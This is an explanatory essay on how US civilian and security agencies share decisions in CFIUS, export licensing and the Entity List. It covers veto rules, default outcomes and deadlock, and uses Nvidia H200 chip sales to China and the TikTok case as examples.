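# Deadlock, security vetoes and unclear responsibility when civilian and security agencies decide together

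## What hybrid review bodies are and why governments split the decision

A hybrid review body is a standing arrangement in which civilian and security agencies must both take part in a government decision. Civilian agencies mainly handle commerce, finance, energy, science or diplomacy, while security agencies mainly handle defence, intelligence or homeland security. In the United States, such arrangements govern foreign takeovers, the export of sensitive technology, the nuclear stockpile and, under Executive Order 14409, the testing of the most capable AI models. Supporters expect better-informed decisions, but critics expect delay, weak compromises and failures that nobody answers for.

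A licence to sell AI chips to China is a decision of this type. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, an older AI processor from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the terms in January. The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses. It committed to reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case if the applicant met certain security requirements. The South China Morning Post's *US launches review of Nvidia’s H200 chip sales to China* (2025) reported that the Departments of State, Energy and Defense also took part in the reviews.

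Each side sees part of the problem. Commerce officials know the buyer, product and quantity in each application, and they deal with American sellers every day. Defense officials are better placed to judge which Chinese firms work with the armed forces, and the Pentagon publishes a register, the 1260H list, of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Licence data released by a House committee in November 2026 show how hard it can be to combine these two kinds of knowledge. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May, Commerce had cleared four Chinese companies to buy 272,000 AI chips. Tencent was cleared to buy 150,000 of them, although the Pentagon had put it on the list in January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three (Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and named them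 again in June, after Commerce had approved the sales.

So a place on the Pentagon's list did not by itself bar a licence, and the Pentagon changed its public position on three of the buyers twice within months. But Commerce approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba had requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

The labels "civilian" and "security" describe an agency's main work and are a poor predictor of which side it will take. In February 2026, the State Department, a civilian agency by the definition above, was reportedly the department holding out for tougher conditions on the H200.

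### Vetoes, escalation and three suspected faults

A veto is one participant's formal or practical power to stop a decision that the others support. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) sort shared mandates into four types. Agencies may have the same function, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust. They may have neighbouring jurisdictions, as in food safety, where one department inspects meat and another agency regulates most other foods. They may have different missions but need each other for certain tasks, as when park managers and border police work on the same land. Finally, the law may require all of them to agree, for instance before anyone builds a power line across federal land. Freeman and Rossi consider this concurrence requirement the most troublesome because it gives each agency a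 veto over the project.

An agency can also have a veto in practice without such a rule. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency planning a major project must consult the wildlife services but is formally free to ignore their advice. Freeman and Rossi point out that it can seldom do so in practice, because it would risk penalties and defeat in court. Export licensing is somewhat similar. Commerce makes the final decision, but a determined objection from another department can delay a licence.

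When agencies cannot settle a dispute, they may escalate it, which means sending it to a more senior body and eventually to the president. The default outcome is what happens if they never agree. For example, the deal waits, no licence is issued, or the product goes on sale.

Critics suspect arrangements like these of three faults. One is the lowest-common-denominator decision, which goes only as far as the least willing participant accepts. If three departments would license 100,000 chips, a fourth would accept only 10,000, and the licence covers 10,000, then the fourth has in effect set the limit, whatever the merits of the larger figure.

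A pretextual objection is an official's stated security concern whose real purpose is economic or political. Outsiders have trouble detecting it because a sincere objection would be worded the same way and often rest on the same secret evidence. Mixed motives make detection even harder. Business Today reports that the January rule on the H200 also required the United States to receive 25% of the sales revenue, so one licensing policy combined fiscal and security terms.

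Responsibility is diffused when tasks are divided so that nobody can hold a single agency to account for a failure. If licensed chips turned up in a Chinese weapons programme, Commerce could blame the departments that had reviewed the application, and those departments could blame Commerce, which made the final decision. Freeman and Rossi accept that agencies with shared duties may shirk them and blame each other. They add that legislators can also take credit for popular decisions and blame the agencies they do not oversee. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that laws compelling agencies to coordinate may also make it less clear who is accountable within the executive and shield the agencies from the president's control.

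### Three American arrangements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The Treasury secretary chairs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists the other members as the secretaries of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the attorney general, the trade representative and the president's science adviser. The director of national intelligence supplies a threat analysis but has no vote. The committee can clear a deal, recommend that the president prohibit it, or settle on a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the parties accept conditions that reduce the risk. In 2024 it reviewed 325 filings and adopted mitigation measures for 25 of them. Presidents rarely prohibit deals and had done so 11 times by April 2026.

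Export licensing is based on Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995 and the White House published as *Administration Of Export Controls* (1995). The Commerce secretary makes the final decision on a licence, while State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Senior officials from the same departments sit on the committees that hear disputes, and the intelligence services again attend without a vote. In 2018 Congress wrote into law its view that export licensing should stay consistent with the 1995 procedures, according to the text on GovInfo.

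The Pentagon designs and deploys the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department, maintains the warheads. The warheads have to meet military requirements for number and yield, so people often call the Pentagon the agency's "customer", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Weapons Council and Its Critical Role in Developing a Budget*. Senior officials from both departments, including the Pentagon's head of acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, settle shared questions about the stockpile in the Nuclear Weapons Council.

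### The case for splitting authority

Divided authority is common in American government. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on interagency policymaking, cites a count by Farhang and Yaver (2016) in which the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies. In a reply to Freeman and Rossi, Biber (2012) says governments will always have to balance lumping decisions together against splitting them up.

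Some of the splitting is accidental. Congress adds new powers to old ones over decades, and the result may be a system that no legislature would vote for as a whole. But Freeman and Rossi also give reasons why a legislature might split authority deliberately, and the first is expertise. Their best example is a joint rule on vehicle standards written by the environmental and road safety regulators. The two agencies formed common technical teams, pooled their data and reviewed each other's cost-benefit models. The safety regulator revised parts of its model based on the environmental agency's research. Each agency kept its own model, so the government had two independent estimates, both better than before, whereas a single merged agency would probably have kept only one.

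A second agency also protects against the failure of the first. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling regulator that neglects safety and a Coast Guard inspection that catches the violation anyway. Agencies with different missions also raise considerations that an insular agency would rather overlook. In chip licensing, one agency has to ask about military use and another has to ask about the downsides of a refusal.

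Splitting a decision also guards against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interest it is supposed to control. An industry must lobby several agencies instead of one to influence the decision, which costs more, and a strong agency can make up for a weak one. Freeman and Rossi are writing about private interest groups, but the argument applies just as well to security services, which get the blame when a dangerous sale goes through and seldom face consequences for stopping harmless ones. A civilian participant makes them defend a refusal. Congress had a similar concern after the Second World War when it created the Atomic Energy Commission, the ancestor of today's warhead agency, to put nuclear energy under civilian control, according to the Department of Defense's history of the arrangement.

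Freeman and Rossi's last argument, that shared authority can produce compromise, complicates the complaint that joint decisions are weak. It draws on a 1989 model by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast in which the president, the House and the Senate decide how strict car emission standards should be and how far to protect established manufacturers. Each has a preferred mix of the two, but all three would prefer any policy within a certain range to no change. An environmental agency acting alone would choose a policy outside that range on one side, and a transport agency would choose one outside it on the other. If the two must decide together, the result will lie somewhere between their positions and could fall within the range, so the lawmakers give the job to both. The model doesn't guarantee that the agencies will settle on such a policy, and one agency may dominate the other. But a decision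 that disappoints every participating agency may be the compromise the legislature wanted. To show that a joint decision is too weak, a critic needs some standard other than the wishes of the department that wanted more.

Freeman and Rossi acknowledge a weakness in the capture argument. Where each agency holds a veto, an interest group that captures one of them could disable the whole enterprise. Spreading authority makes it harder for such a group to win approval for what it wants, but may make it easier to block what it opposes. They propose closer coordination, with a strong central arbiter if needed, but coordination has a mixed record. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate federal permits for power lines. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and applicants kept going from one agency to the next until a new agreement in 2009 set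 timelines and named different lead agencies. Merging agencies does not guarantee a solution either. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed all or part of some forty agencies after 2001, but disputes over jurisdiction persisted in drug enforcement and elsewhere.

Applying the argument to security decisions raises a larger difficulty. Most of Freeman and Rossi's evidence comes from environmental, financial and consumer regulation, where agencies publish draft rules, answer comments and defend the result in court. They rely on that openness when they argue that coordination keeps agencies accountable. Hybrid review bodies are much less open. The law forbids CFIUS to disclose what companies file with it, with limited exceptions, and the committee will not confirm that it has received a filing about a particular deal. Executive Order 12981 creates no right to judicial review. Coordination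 may well still add expertise when it is confidential, but the gains in accountability are much more doubtful, since only the participants can see who argued for what.

### Why the default outcome matters

When agencies disagree for long enough, the default outcome becomes the decision, so delay benefits whoever prefers that outcome. For Nvidia's H200 chips, the default was no sale to China, because Nvidia could not ship without a licence. In February 2026 Commerce had finished its analysis while State pressed for tighter restrictions, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*, which carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story that Reuters could not verify. Nvidia's Chinese customers held back their orders until they knew the conditions. The delay gave State part of what it wanted and hurt both Nvidia and the department that favoured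 the sale.

The reverse happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. To restrict it, Commerce would have to place it on the Entity List, its register of companies subject to export restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* relays an Axios report based on six unnamed senior sources. According to Axios, the president approved action against suspected diversion three times in 2026, and the heads of the Treasury, State and Defense wanted Megaspeed restricted, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held back, warning that tighter controls could set off a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. If the account is right, Commerce did not need a veto over the other departments,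 because the company stayed off the list as long as Commerce did nothing.

Defaults can also be provisional. Most foreign investors do not have to notify CFIUS, so an unreported takeover can go ahead, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it remains open to review indefinitely and that the president may later order the buyer to sell. A single procedure can also set opposite defaults for different parties. A company that hears nothing about its export licence may not ship, but under the 1995 order a reviewing department that gives no recommendation within 30 days of receiving a complete application is treated as having no objection. To stop a sale, the department has to recommend denial and cite the legal grounds.

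## What happens when agencies disagree: the rules in CFIUS and export licensing

CFIUS and the export licensing system both have written rules for disputes, with deadlines at each stage, and disputes that remain unresolved go to the president. In CFIUS, no official below the president can overrule a dissenting department, whereas in export licensing one Commerce official usually decides first, and any department that disagrees has to appeal.

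### CFIUS, from the notice to the president

CFIUS has nine voting members. The statute, as published by GovInfo, names seven of them and lets the president add others, which is how the trade representative and the science adviser got their seats. The secretary of labor is a nonvoting member.

A case normally begins when the companies file a written notice. If they concede that the committee has jurisdiction over the deal, the committee has ten business days to comment on the notice or accept it. Companies can instead file a declaration, a short form of about five pages, which the committee must answer within 30 days. The committee may respond by asking for a full notice.

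Once CFIUS accepts the notice, it has up to 45 days for the review. The Treasury secretary chooses one or more members as lead agency to handle the case and negotiate any conditions. Within the first 30 days the director of national intelligence must deliver an analysis of the threat, including the views of the relevant intelligence services.

The case can end there, but the committee must open an investigation if it finds a threat that the companies have not resolved, if a foreign government would control the business, or if a foreign buyer would control critical infrastructure in a way that could harm security. It must also investigate if the lead agency recommends it and the committee agrees. For government-controlled and infrastructure deals, the Treasury secretary and the head of the lead agency can skip the investigation if they jointly determine that the deal will not harm security.

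An investigation may take another 45 days. The Treasury secretary can extend it once, by 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President* defines such circumstances as an event beyond anyone's control or a need to protect national security. The second ground could fit almost any serious dispute, but only the head or deputy head of the lead agency can request the extension.

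Under the statute, a committee member that sees an unresolved risk must do more than withhold its agreement. It must recommend suspending the deal, imposing conditions or sending the case to the president, and contribute to an analysis of the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences. If the committee does not reach consensus on that recommendation, the members who prefer another course must justify it in writing. Both sides therefore leave a record, but it is not public.

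The statute sets no number of votes for settling such a disagreement. To close a case without the president, senior officials from the Treasury and the lead agency must certify to Congress that the committee has determined that no national security concerns remain unresolved. They would find that hard to sign while another department disagreed. A dissenting department therefore has a lot of leverage but not a strict veto, because it can push the decision up to the president but cannot block the deal itself.

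The committee refers a case to the president if it wants him to block the deal, cannot decide whether to recommend that, or wants him to decide. When members disagree, the Treasury secretary sends him a report with their differing views, as happened with Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel in December 2024. The president then has 15 days to announce a decision. To block a deal, he must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security. He must also conclude that other laws, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, give him too little authority to deal with the threat. The courts cannot review his action or those findings.

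The three main stages add up to 105 days, or 120 with the extension. A case can last longer because the clock starts only when the committee accepts the notice, and it stops when government funding lapses. Companies can also, with the committee's approval, withdraw and refile a notice, which starts a new review. The committee may suspend a pending deal while it works, but only the president can prohibit one. Delay during the process therefore favours whoever wants the deal to fail, but inaction by the president at the end would favour the buyer.

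### An export licence dispute

Executive Order 12981, in the amended text on GovInfo, gives Commerce nine days after registering an application to check it and refer it to the other departments. Defense, State and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The implementing regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, also lets them recommend approval with conditions.

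If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. The Commerce secretary appoints its chair, who considers the departments' recommendations and anything the applicant says in person, and then decides alone. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, explains in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee* that the chair is a career civil servant employed by Commerce but is supposed to act independently, like a judge applying the regulations to the facts. The order gives no reason for having one person decide. As Kim understands it, the aim was to keep politics out of decisions at this level and stop any single agency from dominating. A department that disliked the policy was supposed to seek a change in the regulations rather than a ruling that contradicted them.

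The losing department has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal and cite its legal basis. Assistant secretaries from the four departments, or their deputies, decide by majority vote. A department that loses there can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the four secretaries. The head of the department must write the letter for this second appeal. The board also votes by majority, and a dissenting secretary can take the case to the president.

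| Stage | How it ends | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks and refers the application | Referral to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Departments review it | Each recommends approval or denial; silence counts as no objection | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides, except for a few technologies | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | The decision becomes final if nobody appeals | 5 | 58 |
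| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | The vote becomes final if nobody appeals | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | The vote becomes final if nobody appeals | 5 | 90 |
| President | Decides alone | No deadline | – |

The total matches the 90 days within which the government must settle an application or refer it to the president. But an application can take much longer, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, and while US officials check the foreign recipient or wait for assurances from its government. It also stops for consultations that an international agreement requires and for certain notifications to Congress. The limits for single stages may also be less strict in practice. The order requires the Operating Committee's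 chair to decide within 14 days, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as the average.

Kim wrote in 2021 that only about 1% of export license applications had traditionally gone to the Operating Committee, and that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions. Out of 10,000 applications, that would mean about 100 disputes and five to ten appeals. Cases rarely reached the Review Board. However, the Operating Committee's workload had grown sharply after new restrictions on the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC left officials unsure what to approve.

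Only four departments vote, so they can tie. The executive order has no rule for ties, but according to Kim, a tie at the Advisory Committee leaves in place the decision of the Operating Committee chair, who is a Commerce employee. If the chair approves a sale and Defense and State appeal, they need a third vote, from Commerce or Energy, to overturn the approval. A tie would also preserve a denial, so the chair's decision carries extra weight either way.

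Critics have argued that Commerce uses this position to override the Pentagon. Kim disagrees, saying that the great majority of the chair's decisions in recent years followed unanimous recommendations, which suggests that departments often came to agree once a case reached the committee. She says that when the chair departed from Defense's advice, the facts did not support the advice or it did not meet the legal requirements for a denial. Kim is largely defending her own decisions, and outsiders cannot check them because the committee's discussions are confidential. Her figures are also of little help in judging the few cases that mattered most to the Pentagon.

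A lone objection from Defense therefore has less effect in export licensing than in CFIUS, where it is enough to prevent consensus and send the case to the president. Defense can also take a licence dispute to the president, but it may have to lose three times first, and the last two appeals each need a letter from the secretary. These requirements probably discourage appeals on minor cases. They also mean that a department can lose disputes it cares about moderately without anyone more senior looking at them.

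### Majority votes and the Export Dispute Resolution Act

The Operating Committee votes on cases involving a few technologies. The amended order requires a vote for commercial communications satellites and for the technology behind the hottest parts of commercial jet engines, where these items have moved from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's control list. Congress added emerging and foundational technologies in 2018. Under section 4822 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, matters in all three groups "may be decided by majority vote". The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the committee has to vote on the third group, though Kim assumed it would. She noted that the vast majority of the committee's cases in 2021 involved neither satellites nor jet engines, so the exception had little practical effect.

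The *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (H.R. 7962) would make the exception much wider. Representative Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026. The bill would replace "may" with "shall" and add matters relating to countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo. It defines these countries as Russia and those listed in one table of the State Department's arms regulations. The table includes China, so disputes over AI chips for Chinese buyers would go to a vote. If the committee could not reach a majority, the chair would decide.

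The bill would mainly change cases where the other three departments oppose the chair. At present the chair can approve a sale to a Chinese company over their objections, and they have to appeal to stop it. Under the bill they would block the sale by three votes to one, and Commerce would have to appeal. The result after an appeal might well be the same, since the three departments already have the votes to win at the Advisory Committee. A two–two split would still leave the decision with the chair, so Defense would need two allies to benefit. Three departments in favour of a sale could also outvote a chair inclined to refuse it.

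The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 on 22 April 2026, the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *Export Dispute Resolution Act*. In June, McCormick offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). House support may not be enough. An earlier bill on the same subject, H.R. 6602, passed the House in March 2024 and then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step recorded in The Lobby News' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*.

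### The Entity List: easier to add than to remove

A different body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Bureau of Industry and Security rules let any member agency propose a change. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or modifying its entry takes a unanimous vote.

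With four members voting, adding a company to the list takes three votes, and removing one takes all four. Suppose each agency independently has a 70% chance of supporting each proposal. A proposal to add a company would then pass about 65% of the time, and a proposal to remove one only 24% of the time. The agencies in this example are equally willing to add and remove companies, so the whole difference comes from the voting rule.

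Over time such a rule tends to lengthen the list. If three agencies vote to add a company and all three later change their minds, the company may still stay on the list if the fourth has come to favour the restriction. The committee regularly reviews whether the grounds for each entry still apply, but it must also be unanimous to act on a review. A listed company can ask for removal and the agencies must vote on the request, but if they refuse, the company cannot use the bureau's ordinary appeals procedure.

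Two features weaken the bias. An agency that loses a vote can escalate to the Advisory Committee, then the Review Board and finally the president, and the two upper committees can remove a company by majority vote. A single holdout can therefore make removal slower and harder for the others, but cannot prevent it permanently. The unanimity rule also covers modifications that make an entry stricter, so if three agencies wanted a tougher licensing policy for a company already on the list, the fourth could block it at the first stage.

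One argument for the asymmetry is that a mistaken removal may let a weapons programme buy technology that nobody can recover, whereas a mistaken listing mostly means lost sales. But this justifies caution only when the possible harm is grave and hard to reverse, and the same voting rule applies to every company on the list.

Commerce also has some control over timing. The committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to postpone, a limit that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. But the 30 days begin only when the Commerce chair circulates the proposal. The Commerce bureau then drafts the published change. This control helps explain how Commerce could reportedly hold up the listing of Megaspeed against the wishes of State and Defense. Under the rules, either department could have proposed the listing and tried to win a majority without Commerce, but the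 proposal had to go through a committee that Commerce ran.

### The veto-player model

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general way to analyse such rules in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In the simplest version of the model, each player has an ideal policy on a single scale and prefers options closer to it. A change can happen only if every veto player prefers it to the outcome without an agreement.

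In a simple example, strictness runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a complete ban). A civilian agency's ideal is 0.2, a security agency's is 0.8, and both must agree to any change. If the starting point is 0, the civilian agency will accept any value up to 0.4, which is as far from its ideal as 0 is. The security agency prefers any value above 0, so both would accept anything between 0 and 0.4. They will settle between 0.2 and 0.4, because below 0.2 both prefer a stricter rule.

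If the starting point is instead 0.5, the civilian agency accepts only lower values and the security agency accepts only higher ones, so they cannot agree on any change. The same is true of every starting point from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Starting point | Civilian agency accepts | Security agency accepts | Where they can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.4 | Anything above 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Anything above 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
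| 0.5 | Anything below 0.5 | Anything above 0.5 | No change possible |
| 1 | Anything below 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The first and last rows describe the same two agencies with the same views. They end up between 0.2 and 0.4 if the rules permit everything until they agree, and between 0.6 and 0.8 if the rules forbid everything until then. In this example, the default outcome matters more than anything the agencies say to each other, because it determines which of them can accept a failure to agree.

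In the second row, a starting point of 0.1 is better than 0 for both agencies, but it leaves less room for new restrictions because the civilian agency has less to gain from a deal. A weak rule already in force can therefore make a stronger one harder to adopt.

The outcome also depends on which agency makes the proposal. Starting from 0, if one agency could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a security agency would propose just under 0.4 and a civilian agency would propose 0.2. The lead agency in a CFIUS case may have some of this power because it negotiates the conditions with the companies.

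Adding a third veto player may not change what agencies can agree on. If the status quo is 0, an agency with an ideal of 0.5 would accept everything the other two could agree on, but one with an ideal of 0.1 would reject anything above 0.2 and lower the range of possible agreements to between 0.1 and 0.2. The number of members in a body such as CFIUS is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for them to agree. Nine departments with similar views may behave like one or two, while a single outlier can make agreement much harder.

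The model does not show that deadlock is a fault, because the frozen position of 0.5 is halfway between the two agencies' positions and a neutral observer might be content with it.

The simple model also leaves out the president. In both CFIUS and export licensing, he can end up deciding if the agencies fail to agree, so each agency compares an offer with what it expects him to do. Suppose both expect him to choose 0.6, and each considers escalating as bad as an outcome 0.1 further from its ideal. The civilian agency would then accept anything up to 0.7 and the security agency anything from 0.5 upwards, so they can settle anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, whereas the simple model predicted deadlock. If escalating were no trouble, 0.6 would be the only value acceptable to both. The wish to avoid that trouble may partly explain why so few licence disputes go beyond the Operating Committee. An agency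 can also gain a lot just by persuading the others that the president is on its side.

Real negotiations also differ from the model because they seldom concern one scale. A mitigation agreement may cover who sits on the board, who can see customer data and where a factory operates, and departments can trade concessions on one point for gains on another. That makes agreement easier than the example suggests, although departments may also make it harder by exaggerating their objections to get a better bargain.

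### How nine possible objections add up

Even if each agency rarely objects, at least one of them may object fairly often. Suppose each of nine agencies objects to 5% of deals, independently of the rest. The probability that all nine let a deal pass is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 0.63, so at least one agency objects to about 37% of deals. With four agencies, as in export licensing, the figure would be about 19%.

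The calculation shows that a committee can be demanding even when each member is fairly relaxed, but 37% is not a forecast for CFIUS, because its members' objections are not independent. The members all receive the same threat analysis from the director of national intelligence and read the same filings from the companies. A deal that worries the Defense Department because the buyer has ties to a foreign military will probably worry Homeland Security as well.

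If objections cluster on the same deals, fewer deals draw any objection. Suppose 10% of deals look risky and each agency objects to 41% of those, but to only 1% of the others. Each agency still objects to 5% of all deals, but the share that draws at least one objection falls from 37% to about 18%. If all nine agencies always objected to the same deals, that share would be 5%.

Specialisation makes agencies less likely to object to the same cases. On export licences, Energy concentrates on nuclear risks, while Defense looks mainly at military ones, including regional stability. Kim adds that departments may define national security differently when a case has no obvious military use. If nine agencies objected to an average of 5% of deals each, and never to the same deal, 45% of deals would face at least one objection. Depending on how much the agencies' objections overlap, the share could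 be anywhere from 5% to 45%.

CFIUS does not publish its members' individual objections, so outsiders cannot tell where in that range it falls. About 8% of filings in 2024 led to mitigation measures, but this figure helps little because it leaves out objections that a department later dropped and deals that companies abandoned. Whether a department objects also depends on what it expects the others to do. An official who expects a colleague to object may keep quiet to avoid being blamed for holding up the deal, while one who expects to be alone in objecting may decide that the case is not worth taking to the president.

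## Deadlock and delay

Few disputes between agencies reach the president. From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 full notices with CFIUS and presidents issued nine decisions, about one for every 250 notices, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. Those nine cases may not all have involved a split like the one over Nippon Steel, because the committee also refers a deal when its members agree that the president should block it.

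Disputes over export licences are somewhat more common, but departments settle most of them at the lowest level. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the Bureau of Industry and Security processed 37,943 applications that year. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, or 1.6%, and 45 of those went on to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, about one application in 840. Both shares are close to those that Mi-Yong Kim, the Operating Committee's former chair, described in 2021. The main text of the bureau's report for fiscal 2025 has no such count, so it does not show whether disputes have become more frequent since. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach to Preventing PRC Access*, a law firm's summary of a House committee report, cites an earlier increase of 60% in the Operating Committee's non-consensus decisions over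 fiscal years 2017 to 2019.

### Withdrawing and refiling

Far more CFIUS notices end in withdrawal than in a presidential decision. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices they filed in 2025. They refiled 51 and abandoned the deal in the other ten cases. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) calculates that the share of notices withdrawn and refiled has risen for two years in a row.

| Year | Notices | Investigations | Withdrawn | Share withdrawn and refiled | Presidential decisions |
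|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 18% | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 20% | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 25% | 2 |

In most of the 2025 withdrawals, the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. These delays came mainly from bargaining between the government and the companies. The departments may also have disagreed among themselves about what to demand, but the annual report does not cover this.

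Of the ten abandoned deals, three failed for commercial reasons. In the other seven, the committee either could not find conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions that the companies refused. So for every deal the president decided in 2025, three or four ended over security concerns without reaching him.

The committee's review and investigation are together supposed to last 90 days, though a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day. Cases that closed during an investigation took a median of 91 days, so at least half of them used all the ordinary time available. The count restarts when a notice is refiled, so a deal that needs two full rounds takes about six months. The published figures also leave out days on which the clock stopped. In 2025 and early 2026, lapses in government funding stopped it for more than 120 days in total.

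### Why few escalations do not prove agreement

An agency may disagree with a decision and still let it pass. Suppose departments privately disagree about 1,000 out of 10,000 licence applications. In 700 of these cases, the dissenting department gives way because it expects to lose or does not want to trouble a senior official. In another 150 the applicant withdraws, and 50 are still waiting at the end of the year. The Operating Committee hears the remaining 100. The recorded dispute rate would be 1%, even though departments disagreed about 10% of applications. Nobody outside the government knows the real proportions, but disagreements do end in each of these ways, and all of them lower the official count.

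Licensing statistics omit sales for which companies never apply. BIS approved most of the applications it received to supply Chinese companies on its Entity List. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS and export lawyers attributed this partly to self-selection, because most companies do not apply if they expect a refusal. This would also reduce the number of recorded disputes, since the sales companies don't attempt are likely to be the ones departments would have disagreed about.

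In fiscal 2023, BIS returned 4,998 applications without action and denied 580. Returning an application closes it without a decision on the export. Many are returned for reasons such as missing information or a product that needs no licence, but a return can also let the departments avoid an argument.

Undecided cases are even harder to see, because the average processing time covers only finished applications. If an office completes 100 simple applications in 30 days each and leaves 20 difficult ones undecided, its average is 30 days. The average will jump when the office decides the difficult ones, perhaps years later and under different leadership.

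The dispute rate also counts an argument over one shipment of laboratory equipment the same as an argument over 75,000 AI chips. It can therefore be low even when there is serious conflict over the few decisions that matter most to the Pentagon or the industry.

### TikTok

The TikTok case lasted about six years, most of them after CFIUS finished its formal work. TikTok's parent ByteDance, which has extensive operations in China, had acquired the video app Musical.ly and relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) describes what followed. CFIUS sent ByteDance a questionnaire about the acquisition in 2019. On 1 August 2020 it concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risk, and referred the case to President Trump. Two weeks later he ordered ByteDance to give up the assets that supported TikTok's American operations.

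Up to that point, escalation had worked as intended. The committee reached a conclusion and the president acted on it. But ByteDance and TikTok challenged the order in court, and President Biden took office before the court ruled. In February 2021 the court suspended the case at both sides' request, so the new administration could review the matter and look for an alternative to a sale.

The negotiations were serious. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges in which CFIUS asked questions. The case file published by the Supreme Court (2024) includes a redacted draft agreement dated 23 August 2022. The agreement would have put American operations under a separate subsidiary, required government approval of key managers and given ByteDance only limited access to Americans' personal data. The American software company Oracle would have inspected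 the source code, and in certain circumstances the government could have ordered TikTok to shut down the platform in the United States.

The government found the draft inadequate because some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance could still have influenced the platform. Officials also doubted that the companies would comply in good faith, and said the government lacked the resources and visibility to check. This last objection would apply to any complicated mitigation agreement, even a well-drafted one.

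TikTok and the government disagree about who ended the talks. In its petition to the appeals court, TikTok alleged that CFIUS broke off serious discussion after August 2022, gave no reason, and in March 2023 insisted on a sale. The government maintained that it had studied the proposal and found that only a sale would be sufficient. The courts did not have to resolve this dispute. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court wrote that negotiations had "stalled" and that the parties never finalised an agreement.

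Meanwhile, TikTok kept operating under ByteDance's ownership. It voluntarily adopted some of the proposed safeguards, but the government could not enforce them as a contract. This default outcome suited ByteDance better than it suited the security agencies, which had obtained neither a sale nor a binding agreement.

Congress reversed that default with a law that President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. It barred American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control, so a failure to agree would now shut the app down. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified progress towards a sale. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before it took effect.

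The new default did not hold either. After returning to office, President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and TikTok kept operating for another year. In January 2026, TikTok announced that a joint venture with majority-American ownership had taken over its American operations, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

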